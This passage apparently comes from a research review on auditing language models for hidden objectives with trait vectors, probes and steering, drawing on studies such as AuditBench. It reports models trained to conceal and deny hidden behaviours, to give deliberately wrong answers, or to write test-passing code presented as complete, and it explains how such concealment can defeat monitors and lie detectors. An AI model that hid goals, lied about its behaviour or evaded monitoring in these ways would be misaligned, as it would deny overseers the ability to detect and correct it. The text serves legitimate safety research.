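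If both interventions worked as intended, the difference between them would make sense, because giving reckless advice is close to having a reckless character, whereas writing a particular kind of flawed code could be a fairly isolated skill. Hidden goals may vary in the same way. Uncritically praising researchers at one company resembles a trait, but answering mathematics questions wrongly in English could be much more like writing the flawed code.

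One of Nadaf's results fits the persona selection model poorly. That theory predicts less misalignment if the training prompts explain that the insecure code is for a security course. At this scale, models trained with the explanation gave misaligned responses 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained without it. The first step of training pushed slightly more towards misalignment without the explanation, but this difference didn't appear in the responses.

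### Trait drift from training on falsehoods

The persona directions in these experiments are not standard trait vectors, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did use standard vectors in the test with 50 neutral questions described earlier. They trained Qwen3.6-27B with LoRA on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with five levels of wrongness for each subject. A mildly wrong trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

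The misalignment rate rose from 4% with the mildest mathematics errors to more than 60% with the worst. The dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism vectors showed the largest shifts. In all four subjects, these shifts grew as the training data became more wrong. Nothing in the data was overtly harmful, and the neutral questions weren't about the training subjects. The vectors were therefore detecting a general change in the model, as a trait monitor should.

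After training, the models gave wrong answers but still assigned more probability to the true ones in multiple-choice tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from this mismatch between what a model states and what it believes. Their experiment with false facts, described earlier, supports this. When the training data simply instructed the model to assert the falsehood, misalignment correlated at 0.96 across facts with how strongly the model still represented the truth.

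Concealment training also teaches a model to say something it may believe to be false. If the same mechanism applies, a model that knowingly lies about a hidden objective should have a higher dishonesty projection, even on neutral questions. But the models with the large trait shifts had learned falsehoods about a whole subject and become openly misaligned, so the shifts might reflect that misbehaviour more than the inconsistency behind it. The false-fact experiment is closer to a lie about one goal because it taught each model only one falsehood, but its trait readings came from the training data.

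In the wrong-answer training data, the dishonesty projection generally increased with wrongness within each subject (median rank correlation 0.80). When the researchers pooled the subjects, the projection's correlation with measured misalignment was only 0.05. Each subject started from a different baseline, so a single alarm threshold across subjects would have been almost useless for that trait.

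### Inverted personas

A model's harmful behaviour can also differ from how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six narrow datasets with rank-32 LoRA. They asked each model whether it was more like an AI system described as aligned or one described as misaligned. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials, while those trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one.

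The second group, which Weckauff and colleagues call "inverted-persona" models, still gave harmful responses. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 350 questions and kept the most harmful. The judge rated the kept response harmful for 65% of questions with the insecure-code model, 97% with the security model and 92% with the legal model. Keeping the worst of ten raises these rates, but even 65% implies that at least 10% of individual responses were harmful if the samples were independent. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but less pronounced division.

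In another test, each model had to pick out its own response from a pair in which the other response was much more or much less harmful. The insecure-code model correctly picked 97% of its harmless responses but only 14% of its most harmful ones. This could reflect denial, but a model that always chose the less harmful response would produce the same pattern without recognising its own responses. The inverted models also rated themselves as somewhat misaligned, scoring between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model.

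Weckauff and colleagues also found that the direction separating harmful from harmless responses was nearly perpendicular to the one separating misaligned from aligned self-ratings. They suggest that the model encodes its behaviour and its self-description separately. This is plausible, but the directions might be nearly perpendicular just because answering a question about society and rating oneself are such different tasks. A better comparison would use two directions for the same trait, taken from tasks that differ as much as these do.

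These models show that an Assistant can give a favourable account of itself without being trained to conceal anything, but they aren't evidence that trait vectors would miss its behaviour. The harmful-response directions in the legal and security models had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the direction in the bad-medical model. A direction taken from an openly misaligned model might therefore also detect an inverted model, at least while it is giving harmful answers.

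### How far the evidence applies to hidden objectives

None of these models had a concealed goal or was trained to deny one. The fully fine-tuned insecure-code model also behaved normally on general questions, so its persona reading matched its behaviour. At best, this model's result shows that training can teach a narrow habit without moving the model towards a misaligned persona. For trait vectors to miss a concealed goal, a model would have to pursue that goal while its trait readings stayed normal, and we don't know how often that happens.

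The evidence also comes mainly from Qwen models. Drake and Eberstadt's main contrast held across four seeds, but the loss slopes, the intervention that removed the persona direction and the check on insecure code each came from a single run. The steering result had three seeds but came from a 7B model. Nadaf used one 14B model and only LoRA.

Even so, the first explanation seems more plausible for some kinds of training than others. The politician-loyalty models described earlier learned from contrasting examples, with a penalty for changes in ordinary conversations. Both the examples and the penalty would discourage a general change of character, much as extra capacity seems to in Qwen2.5-32B. A goal that emerged from low-rank training on openly bad behaviour would be more likely to raise a trait projection.

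Before interpreting a null result, an auditor should find out whether the developers used low-rank (LoRA) or full fine-tuning, and should use a reference model that was fine-tuned the same way. Researchers who test trait monitors only on LoRA-trained models may overestimate how well the monitors work on fully fine-tuned ones.

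## Second explanation: the trait directions do not match what changed

A hidden goal might change something much like a character trait, but along directions that the monitor doesn't measure. If so, the auditor has the wrong vectors, and better ones would detect the change. Direction mismatch is therefore the most hopeful of the three explanations, but also the easiest to invoke without evidence, because there is always another direction to try.

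### How much of a shift a vector registers

Suppose training moves the model's mean activation by a distance $s$, at an angle $\theta$ to the trait vector. The projection shift is then

$$\Delta p = s\cos\theta.$$

The monitor registers half of a movement at 60 degrees to the trait vector and none of a movement at 90 degrees. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the trait vector. In 5,120 dimensions that cosine is 0.014, so the direction is within one degree of a right angle to the trait vector.

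A trait vector related to the change should align with it better than a random direction does, but the alignment may still be too weak to detect. Suppose the activations move by 10 units, with a cosine of 0.05 between that movement and the trait vector, more than three times the typical value for a random direction. The projection moves by 0.5, one-twentieth of the full change. If projections vary across responses with a standard deviation of 2, an unpaired test with 50 prompts per model would detect this shift only about a quarter of the time.

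A cosine of 0.05 is not an especially pessimistic assumption, since even Drake and Eberstadt's most misaligned insecure-code model reached only 0.17. An auditor who uses a sycophancy vector on a model that secretly serves a grader has little reason to expect a closer match.

Adding more traits captures little more of the change if their directions are unrelated to it. When a shift points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, $k$ perpendicular vectors together capture an average of $k/d$ of its squared length. Eight vectors capture 0.16% and 53 capture about 1%, so for a shift of 10 units, the captured part is roughly 0.4 or 1 unit long, respectively. Real shifts aren't random, but the calculation explains why one well-chosen vector can capture more of a shift than fifty others.

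The auditor could instead search for the direction that best separates the two models' responses. But with 5,120 dimensions and a few hundred responses, some direction will almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even groups assigned at random. To support a claim of mismatch, the direction must therefore also work on responses, and preferably on models, that were not used to find it.

### Traits missing from the list

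The original experiments concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but larger collections now exist. Zeng and colleagues chose 19 general traits, 17 traits of clinicians, 9 of AI agents and 8 of primary-school teachers. Lu and colleagues released 240 trait vectors and 275 role vectors for the open model Qwen3-32B, so an auditor of that model does not have to build a list from scratch.

*Social Priors* (2026) used these vectors to study how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation. The descriptions changed the model's persona readings, but the study concludes that the persona changes didn't cause the behaviour. In one test, the researchers limited how far activations could drift along the Assistant Axis. The behavioural difference persisted, with expected transfers differing between conditions by 2.263 with the limit and 1.766 without it. The study acknowledges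 that this doesn't rule out every persona-based cause, because the limit applied to only one axis. But it shows that a behaviour can change together with persona readings without depending on the persona dimension that an auditor would probably check first.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how accessible each of their 53 traits is. A judge model scored replies from 0 to 100 for the trait, first without steering and then with the strongest steering they used. They averaged the increase in score over several layers and sorted the traits into three classes.

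| Class | Score without steering | Gain from full steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or extraction fails | 1 | 6 |

The classes are coarse. Moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changes the class of up to ten traits per model, but moving the unsteered score threshold by 5 points changes none.

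Natural traits are mostly the ones that assistant training encourages. A psychologist who didn't know the steering results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, and six of those were natural in both models. All ten undesirable traits were steerable or intractable. Steering had its largest effects on traits that clearly differ from the model's default behavior. In Qwen3-8B, the five most steerable traits included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination.

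The standard method may be poorly suited to auditing concealed goals, because it seems to work best on traits that are obvious in a reply, and concealment training teaches the model to keep its replies unremarkable. A trait such as "opportunistic" sounds closer to a hidden agenda, but it is natural in both models. A small projection shift on that trait could mean that the goal has no effect on it, or that the model already had nearly as much of it as the vector can measure.

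Validating a longer list also takes a lot of computation. Zeng and colleagues needed an average of 9.6 GPU-hours per trait to test Qwen3-8B at every combination of layer and steering strength. At that rate, 240 traits would take about 2,300 GPU-hours. They propose predicting a trait's class from its unsteered score alone, which agreed with the full test for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Even with this shortcut, the auditor has to check separately that each vector detects its trait.

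Even a trait on the list may have more than one direction. Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on five sycophancy datasets and found that the datasets fell into two clusters. A probe trained on one cluster worked well within it but poorly on the other. Probes transferred better between clusters when they used only an activation's position along the three main dimensions of variation among sycophantic and non-sycophantic personas. They found no such division for deception. Mahadik and Skapars used two small Llama models and say the clusters could be an artefact of how they built the persona dimensions. Still, a single "sycophancy" vector may well cover one kind of sycophancy and miss another.

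### Vectors from prompted role-play

Researchers normally compute trait vectors from the activations of a model prompted to display the trait. Those activations may partly represent the instruction, or the fact that the model is playing a role. A model with a hidden objective has no such instruction in its prompt, so it might represent the trait along a different direction.

Cooney and colleagues tested a lie detector on their trained gender models and on the original models given a system prompt that describes the same secret. The detector, called the Did-You-Lie probe, reads activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. They had trained it on lies that system prompts requested. On the prompted models, it had an AUC of 90% to 93% and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 85%. It did worse on the trained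 models. The behaviour was the same in both cases, so fine-tuning is a plausible cause of the drop. Two other detectors did badly even on the prompted models, which suggests that their poor performance was due mainly to the kind of lie, not to fine-tuning.

Role-play and training can also affect a model's beliefs differently. A LessWrong post, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, tests this by challenging models on false claims. In one example, a model playing a character backs down when challenged about the luminiferous aether and says the subject is beyond its competence. Models with emergent misalignment stood by their misaligned claims about half the time, often just repeating them. The post also reports that the fine-tuning behind emergent misalignment broadly shifts the model's representation of truth. If so, a vector taken from role-play, where the model still believes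 the claims are false, may be a poor guide to a model that training has partly convinced.

Other evidence counts against a general mismatch between prompted and trained behaviour. Nadaf's persona directions came from prompted descriptions, yet removing them during fine-tuning prevented the misalignment. The standard vectors that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used also moved a lot after training on wrong answers. In both cases the trained models misbehaved openly. Prompted directions therefore seem to transfer quite well to a broad change of character, and the doubt is mainly about whether they transfer to narrow, concealed behaviour.

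### Another checkpoint, layer or token

Fine-tuning may rotate a trait's direction as well as move activations along it. Suppose the trait's direction in the audited model has a cosine of 0.7 with the vector from an earlier checkpoint. A shift of 1 unit along the new direction then measures 0.7 along the old vector, and the auditor needs about twice as many prompts to detect it as with the new direction. The rotation would have to be close to 90 degrees to hide a large shift.

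The evidence suggests that a mismatch between checkpoints is not the main problem. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that vectors remained useful through later training, although it covered only evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, and concentrated on cases where steering had a positive effect. Lie-detection experiments also support this view. Cooney and colleagues retrained their detectors for every model organism, so stale detectors can't explain the poor results. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead used an activation oracle trained only on the original model's activations. Its median AUC on eight hidden-goal models was 94%, compared with 91% for a probe trained on each model's own activations. The oracle had an advantage because it reads every layer and has far more capacity, but fine-tuning had evidently not changed the models' representations beyond recognition.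 These were all LoRA models, and full fine-tuning might change the representations more.

The choice of layer can matter more. Zeng and colleagues found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparison, single-layer linear probes at four layers in the deeper half of the network had median AUCs from 74% to 86%. These probes were trained on the same data, so a poor choice of layer could lower the median AUC by 12 percentage points.

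*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong, 2026) offers one reason why layers differ. A model computes a refusal at one stage, but a later stage controls whether the model expresses it, depending on the persona. Treating refusal as a single isolated direction misses this dependence. If a hidden goal works similarly, a monitor at one layer could detect the decision but miss what led to it.

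The choice of token positions raises the same issue. Standard trait readings average over the whole response, whereas the Did-You-Lie probe reads a single "yes" or "no". In preliminary experiments, Mahadik and Skapars found that reading the last token, or learning which tokens to weight, could transfer better than plain averaging, but they haven't yet compared the options systematically.

Lu and colleagues think the assumption that the Assistant persona corresponds to a single linear direction is probably flawed, and that the weights may encode some aspects of the persona that never appear explicitly in the activations. A projection could not recover those aspects at any layer or token.

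### A different persona

The direction of a trait may also depend on which character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, extracted trait vectors again after prompting a model to adopt various personas. A trait such as assertiveness had a materially different vector under different personas, and the differences were consistent across traits. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and in how well probes worked. The paper warns that monitors built on the default Assistant may get worse as a model moves away from it, when auditors most need them.

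Persona dependence explains little if the ordinary, polite Assistant holds the hidden goal, because vectors from that Assistant are then the right ones. It matters more if the contexts that activate the goal bring out another character. Hollinsworth and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own probes. If harmful behaviour arises only when a malicious persona is active, probing at other times may not reveal it.

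Some directions carry over between personas. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction for the default Assistant's preferences between tasks, then used it to steer choices under six personas. Switching from steering against a task to steering towards it raised the probability that the model chose the task from about 5% to about 95%, with an increase of at least 81 percentage points for every persona. The study notes that the direction might track compliance with the persona prompt instead of preference.

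However, this kind of transfer can make a monitor's readings hard to interpret. On open-ended prompts, the same direction appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. A high reading would then indicate enthusiasm, but not what the persona is enthusiastic about. An auditor who had learned what the reading means for the default Assistant could badly misinterpret it for another character.

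### Traits the model refuses to show

A model's refusal can leave the auditor without a vector, as happened with "evil" in gpt-oss-20b. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tuned version that puts completing a task above honesty, consent and authorisation. When they prompted that version to be evil, its replies averaged 55.6 out of 100 for the trait, compared with 3.8 under the opposite prompt. The resulting vector worked best at layer 14 of the original model.

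The original model still refused some requests. In its chain of thought, it would start towards harmful content, identify this, and return to the policy it had learned. So the direction existed and affected behaviour even though the standard method couldn't extract it. "Intractable" describes that method's failure and doesn't mean the model lacks the trait.

An auditor can use the same method if a less restricted relative of the model exists, and a developer will usually have an earlier checkpoint that qualifies. But the relative may differ from the model in several ways. The borrowed vector could partly represent general willingness to comply, which the variant's training encouraged. Zeng and colleagues don't claim that it is the unique direction for harmfulness. They also tested it only by steering, so nobody knows how well projections onto it would detect malice in the original model.

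### What steering can and can't establish

Steering is the usual evidence that a vector represents its trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this evidence can't single out one direction. Let $o$ be the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

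$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where $o_0$ is the unsteered output and the matrix $J$ describes how each logit responds to small changes in the activations. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv.$$

Steering with $v$ therefore gives the same output as steering with $v + v_0$, to this approximation. If a nonzero $v_0$ exists, infinitely many vectors give that same output, and we can't tell from the output which of them the model uses.

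Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changed the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosines with each other ranging from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the measured traits differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case.

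The cosines' negative signs mean little, because the second method used the main direction of variation in the activations, which has no natural sign. The value of −0.54 could as easily have been +0.54. If opposite vectors really do have the same effect on a trait, perhaps neither has much effect.

Their logit measurements also show that the perpendicular directions affect the logits. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed them even more, but a replacement removes the original vector as well as adding a new one. If the two vectors had equal and unrelated effects, adding the new one should cause about $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%, of the change that the replacement causes. For the smaller model, the measured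 ratios were 67% to 73%. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the algebra does, namely that quite different vectors can have similar effects on a trait as a classifier measures it.

Even the weaker claim matters for monitoring, because steering and monitoring use a vector in different ways. Suppose activations have two coordinates and only the first affects how flattering the output is. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$ then steer flattery equally well. Now suppose training moves the mean activation by $(3, -1)$, which makes the model more flattering. The projection onto $(1, 0)$ rises by 3. The projection onto $(1, 3)$ changes by

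$$\frac{1\cdot 3 + 3\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{10}} = 0.$$

An auditor who had validated $(1, 3)$ only by steering would report a null result for a model that had become more flattering. A shift of $(0, 2)$ would raise the projection onto $(1, 3)$ by 1.9 without changing flattery, so the auditor would report an increase that had not happened.

Trait monitoring is still possible. Auditors can observe activations directly, so they don't have to infer a direction from the output alone. A difference of means also includes whatever differed between responses with and without the trait, so it isn't an arbitrary choice among equivalent steering vectors. Some of those differences may reliably indicate the trait even if they don't affect the output. Auditors can test whether a projection separates new responses that show the trait from new responses that don't, and the non-identifiability result has no bearing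 on that test. The practical lesson is to choose vectors and layers by how well they detect the trait, rather than choosing the layer where steering is strongest, as is common.

### Lie detectors that failed and then improved

The closest documented case of mismatch concerns lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities. The first was the Did-You-Lie probe, and the second was the Apollo probe, which is trained on true and false statements under honest and deceptive instructions. The third is meant to detect a lie from a pattern in the model's answer probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after the possible lie.

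On prompted lies, the lie detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 81% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. On the trained models with verified beliefs, it fell to 65% for the Did-You-Lie probe, 52% for the Apollo probe and 50% for the unrelated questions. An auditor with only the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions could easily have concluded that the models' activations and answer probabilities contained no sign of the lies.

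The alarm thresholds caused part of the failure. The Apollo probe's median AUC was 75%, so it tended to score lies above honest answers. But Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and at that threshold it caught few additional lies. A trait monitor with a fixed alarm threshold could fail the same way, which is a reason to report the distribution of projections as well as the number of alarms.

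Hollinsworth and colleagues later tried again on seven of these models, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B, and on their own Bird Labs model. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model's last statement contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Their most elaborate design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. Its AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on the two gender models, and 63% on the mathematics model.

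These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions, the honest answers and the treatment of the chain of thought all differed. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison on the seven shared models, keeping the chain of thought. The honest cases still differed, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used truthful denials of goals the model doesn't have, while Cooney and colleagues had used control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age. The table gives the AUCs.

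| Models | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe | Linear probes, one layer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four modelled on AuditBench | about 74% | 91% | 72–80% |
| Two gender models | about 83% | 95% | 81–92% |
| Mathematics model | about 74% | 70% | 60–79% |
| Median | 75% | 94% | 74–86% |

The first two medians differ by 19 points. Comparing the axial probe with the best of the single-layer probes, which had the same training data, suggests that its design accounts for about 9 of them. Comparing it with the worst single-layer probe would attribute the whole gap to the design. At most about 11 points are left for everything else, including the larger and more varied training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated these other differences, and some have nothing to do with the detector's quality. For example, the Did-You-Lie figures average over two versions of Qwen, and those for individual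 groups of models were read from a published graph. It would therefore be premature to credit the extra data in particular.

The advantage of the more elaborate axial probe also depends on how the auditor questions the model. In the main experiment, the researchers removed the chain of thought, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". A set of linear probes averaged over several layers had a median AUC of 90%, against 91% for the axial probe. With a good follow-up question and several layers, simple linear directions were apparently enough to detect most of the signal. This fits the mismatch explanation well, since the information was already in the activations and the earlier detectors extracted it poorly.

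Hollinsworth and colleagues also computed a baseline from the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" to the follow-up question. Its median AUC was 91.3%, slightly above the axial probe's 90.8%. When the models lied, their answer probabilities still leaned measurably towards a different answer, so an auditor could have detected many of the lies without reading any activations. At a strict false-alarm rate of 2%, however, the median share of lies caught was only 40% for the axial probe and 39% for the answer probabilities.

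This evidence bears only indirectly on a null result from a trait monitor, because it comes from lie probes rather than trait vectors. A lie probe is trained on labelled falsehoods and classifies a particular statement, whereas a dishonesty vector is derived from replies to instructions to be dishonest, and its projection describes the whole response. In form, a trait vector is most like the detectors that did badly, because it is one direction at one layer, usually taken from prompted behaviour and read without a follow-up question. If a dishonesty vector did not respond to a verified lie, it would be reasonable to suspect the vector before concluding that the model's activations contain no trace of the lie.

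## Third explanation: concealment suppresses the signal

The remaining explanation is that training a model to deny its goal removes a trait signal that would otherwise be there. It is natural to suspect this because developers train every hidden-objective model to hide something. But "concealment" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that a model trained to deny its goal still shows its usual character in its replies. Researchers can test this by having a judge score replies from before and after concealment training.

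A stronger claim is that concealment training changes the representation the monitor reads. Testing this requires activations from three versions of the model on the same goal-active prompts. Let $p_0$ be the mean projection onto the trait vector in the original model, $p_1$ the projection after the goal is installed, and $p_2$ the projection after concealment training. If the three values are 10, 12 and 10.1, concealment training has suppressed a signal. If they are 10, 10.1 and 10.1, installing the goal produced little signal to suppress. An auditor who compares only the first and last versions finds a shift of 0.1 in both cases.

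The strongest claim is that the model itself acts to keep its activations unremarkable. Supporting this would require evidence that the trait vector readings depend on whether the model thinks someone is monitoring it, while its pursuit of the goal stays the same.

### Training models to deny a behaviour

*AuditBench* is useful here because it varies the concealment training while holding the hidden behaviour fixed. It contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two strengths of concealment training. Some behaviours are close to character traits, such as flattering the user or becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on. Others are narrower, such as writing code that only handles the known test cases and presenting it as a complete solution.

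Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, including 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about a fictional assistant that has the same behaviour. To produce data for the concealment training, an automated red team tried to extract confessions from a different model, which was prompted to show the behaviour and deny it. The red team sometimes wrote the start of that model's replies. The weaker form of the training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used these conversations after a filter had rewritten every confession. The stronger form, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), uses both good and bad examples, so it also penalised the original confessions. Both forms included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour to stop the models from losing it.

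After concealment training with KTO, the confession rate on test prompts fell from about 9% to about 1% for the conversation-trained models and from about 51% to about 2% for the document-trained models. The training rewarded and penalised only text, so any change in a trait projection would be a side effect.

The models are good at denying the behaviour but much worse at keeping it out of their replies. Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion still appear in ordinary conversation, and an auditor can reliably find them by talking to the model. A good flattery vector should therefore respond to the flattering models even when they firmly deny flattering users. If it didn't, the first explanation to consider would be a flaw in the vector.

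*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) also suggests that the denials are a fairly separate habit. In its experiment, copies of Llama 70B learned the 14 AuditBench behaviours by imitating models with SFT concealment. An auditing model that didn't know the behaviours then read both groups' answers to a direct-question prompt. From three answers, it described the behaviour at least partly correctly for 78% of the copies' samples, compared with 38% for the originals. Imitation apparently passed on the behaviour better than the secrecy. With 50 answers, however, the auditor identified the exact behaviour more often in the originals, 62% to 49%. With two other prompts, it also falsely reported a hidden behaviour in the untrained Llama about half the time.

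The modest claim is well supported for confessions. There is also some evidence about general behaviour, since three of the KTO models kept about 95% of Llama's performance on instruction-following tests, although they sometimes went off topic. But the claim is compatible with both earlier explanations. If the goal is a learned policy, the visible character stays normal because training never changed it. If the monitor has the wrong directions, the replies can look normal on every trait it measures while something else changes. Trait vectors are supposed to follow the traits a model expresses, so when the replies look normal, no further suppression is needed to explain a normal reading.

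### Auditing with 13 tool configurations

AuditBench tests audits with an investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a classifier judges any of them right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs.

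| What the agent can use | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | About 37% success on average |
| Prefilling (writing the start of a reply) | No improvement over chat |
| User sampling (having the model write the user's messages) | Modest improvement |
| Text completion without the chat format | Helps mainly on document-trained models |
| The three tools above, each with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | Clear improvement over chat, with user sampling and text completion above 50% |
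| Results from Petri, an automated auditor | About the same as chat overall, but finds different behaviours |
| Activation oracle | Best tool using activations, better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering with a prefill vector | Better than chat on 6 of 14 behaviours |
| Steering with an honesty vector, sparse autoencoders, or a logit lens (which reads intermediate activations as word predictions) | Mixed, with gains on some behaviours and losses on others |

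The counts out of 14 are for the easiest group, document-trained models with SFT concealment. The percentages come from the first release. The researchers later found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs rewarded the model for writing the user's next message. After they corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated the experiments, the tools with helper models still did best.

Sixteen runs are enough to show large differences but not small ones. When the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, chat alone never found it in the easiest group. The activation oracle led to it in 14 of 16 runs, user sampling with a helper model in all 16, and sparse autoencoders in 3. AuditBench presents the autoencoder result as a case where the tool makes detection possible, but a difference of three successes to none could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23).

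Concealment training made auditing substantially harder. Models trained on conversations and with KTO were the hardest to audit. On these models, the agent often did worse with extra tools than with chat alone, because the tools provided little useful information and produced false leads, which it pursued. Activation-based tools were also less effective on KTO models.

That last result is AuditBench's best evidence that concealment training changes internal representations. The training targeted only what the models write, so it could have left the tools that use activations with an advantage, but it didn't. However, there are more mundane explanations:

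- The researchers tuned the tools on 12 models, all with SFT concealment. The settings may simply suit KTO models less well.
- The agent usually has to confirm a suspicion by talking to the model, which is harder if the model denies everything. A tool can provide good evidence that the agent fails to use.
- The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, where the hidden behaviour may not have been active.

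The benchmark's smaller models also need to be checked for whether they reliably show their stated behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports on 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only 7 of the 13 passed. A normal trait reading on one of the other six might just mean that the behaviour was weak.

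### Steering vectors on hidden-behaviour models

The steering tools are the closest published methods to a trait-vector audit. AuditBench builds its honesty vector from one conversation with two alternative final replies, one honest and one deceptive. It runs both versions through the model being audited and takes the difference between their last-token activations at layer 40 of 80. The tool adds 0.75 times this vector at every token and shows the agent the steered reply beside the normal one. The prefill vector instead compares replies that begin a confession with replies that begin in a generic, helpful way.

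A single pair of replies gives a less reliable direction than the standard method, which averages over many questions so that their subject matter cancels out. Honesty steering also made models admit to misalignment they didn't have, which misled the agent. The weak results of honesty steering are therefore probably due to the quality of the vector at least as much as to the concealment.

The researchers also used the pipeline from Chen and colleagues to build persona vectors for a pirate, a cartoonishly evil character, a Shakespearean speaker and a paranoid one, with 50 contrasting prompt pairs for each. On the 12 development models, steering with these vectors revealed the hidden behaviour less effectively than the honesty and prefill vectors did, so the researchers left them out of the final toolkit.

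AuditBench tested whether pushing a model into an odd character would make it reveal its secret. The result is disappointing for persona-based audits, but it differs from a null result on a trait monitor. A trait monitor measures where the model's own replies lie along a vector, which AuditBench doesn't report. Three of the four characters also have little to do with hiding a goal.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows how much the tool's construction matters. It extracts the honesty direction from a larger contrastive dataset and uses a steering method that accounts for the activations' existing projection onto that direction. With these changes, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on the document-trained AuditBench models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original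 honesty tool.

These ranges cover models with both SFT and KTO concealment, so an honesty direction could evidently still affect the behaviour after the stronger training. If that training had suppressed whatever the direction acts on, a better vector should have helped much less. This favours direction mismatch, or poor steering, over suppression. But the experiment changed the direction and the steering method together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It also left out the conversation-trained models, which are harder to audit. And steering shows that a direction can still affect the output, whereas a monitor works only if the model's activations move along that direction without steering.

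### What remains in the activations

Other experiments test more directly whether information can still be read from a model's activations when the model conceals it. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026), three models received either a benign or a malign directive, with or without a ban on disclosing it. A probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of directive from activations recorded without the ban. The unchanged probe then classified every case under the ban correctly (39 of 39, 87 of 87 and 65 of 65 in the three models).

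The ban moved the activations nearly perpendicular (85 to 94 degrees) to the direction that distinguished the directives, so at most about 9% of the movement was along that direction. Suppression predicts the opposite, and the result is unusually clear because the researchers did not refit the probe. But the directive was in the prompt in both conditions, so the model had to process it either way. A goal that exists only in the weights might behave differently.

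*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines models trained to give hints about a secret word but never say it. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the activations. However, the training and test data included examples from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have learned to recognise each model rather than its word. The researchers also converted the change that fine-tuning made to the activations into word predictions. These pointed towards the secret word, which is some further evidence that the activations encode it.

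*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights that lets a model review its own earlier output as a separate, honest persona. On a Llama 3.3 70B version of Anthropic's score-seeking model, this persona detected concealed exploitation of reward-model flaws with 96% accuracy and could explain which fictional flaw was involved. The explanation must draw on information the model learned in training, since the flaws don't exist outside that training. The result is weaker evidence about a trait signal, because Anthropic's original model would already list the flaws for anyone who knew to ask, so it wasn't concealing its knowledge of them.

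This evidence is indirect because none of it measures a trait projection before and after concealment training. The projection onto a trait vector can fall while the secret remains readable along another direction. Still, researchers found the hidden information each time they looked for it with a suitable method, which makes broad suppression less plausible.

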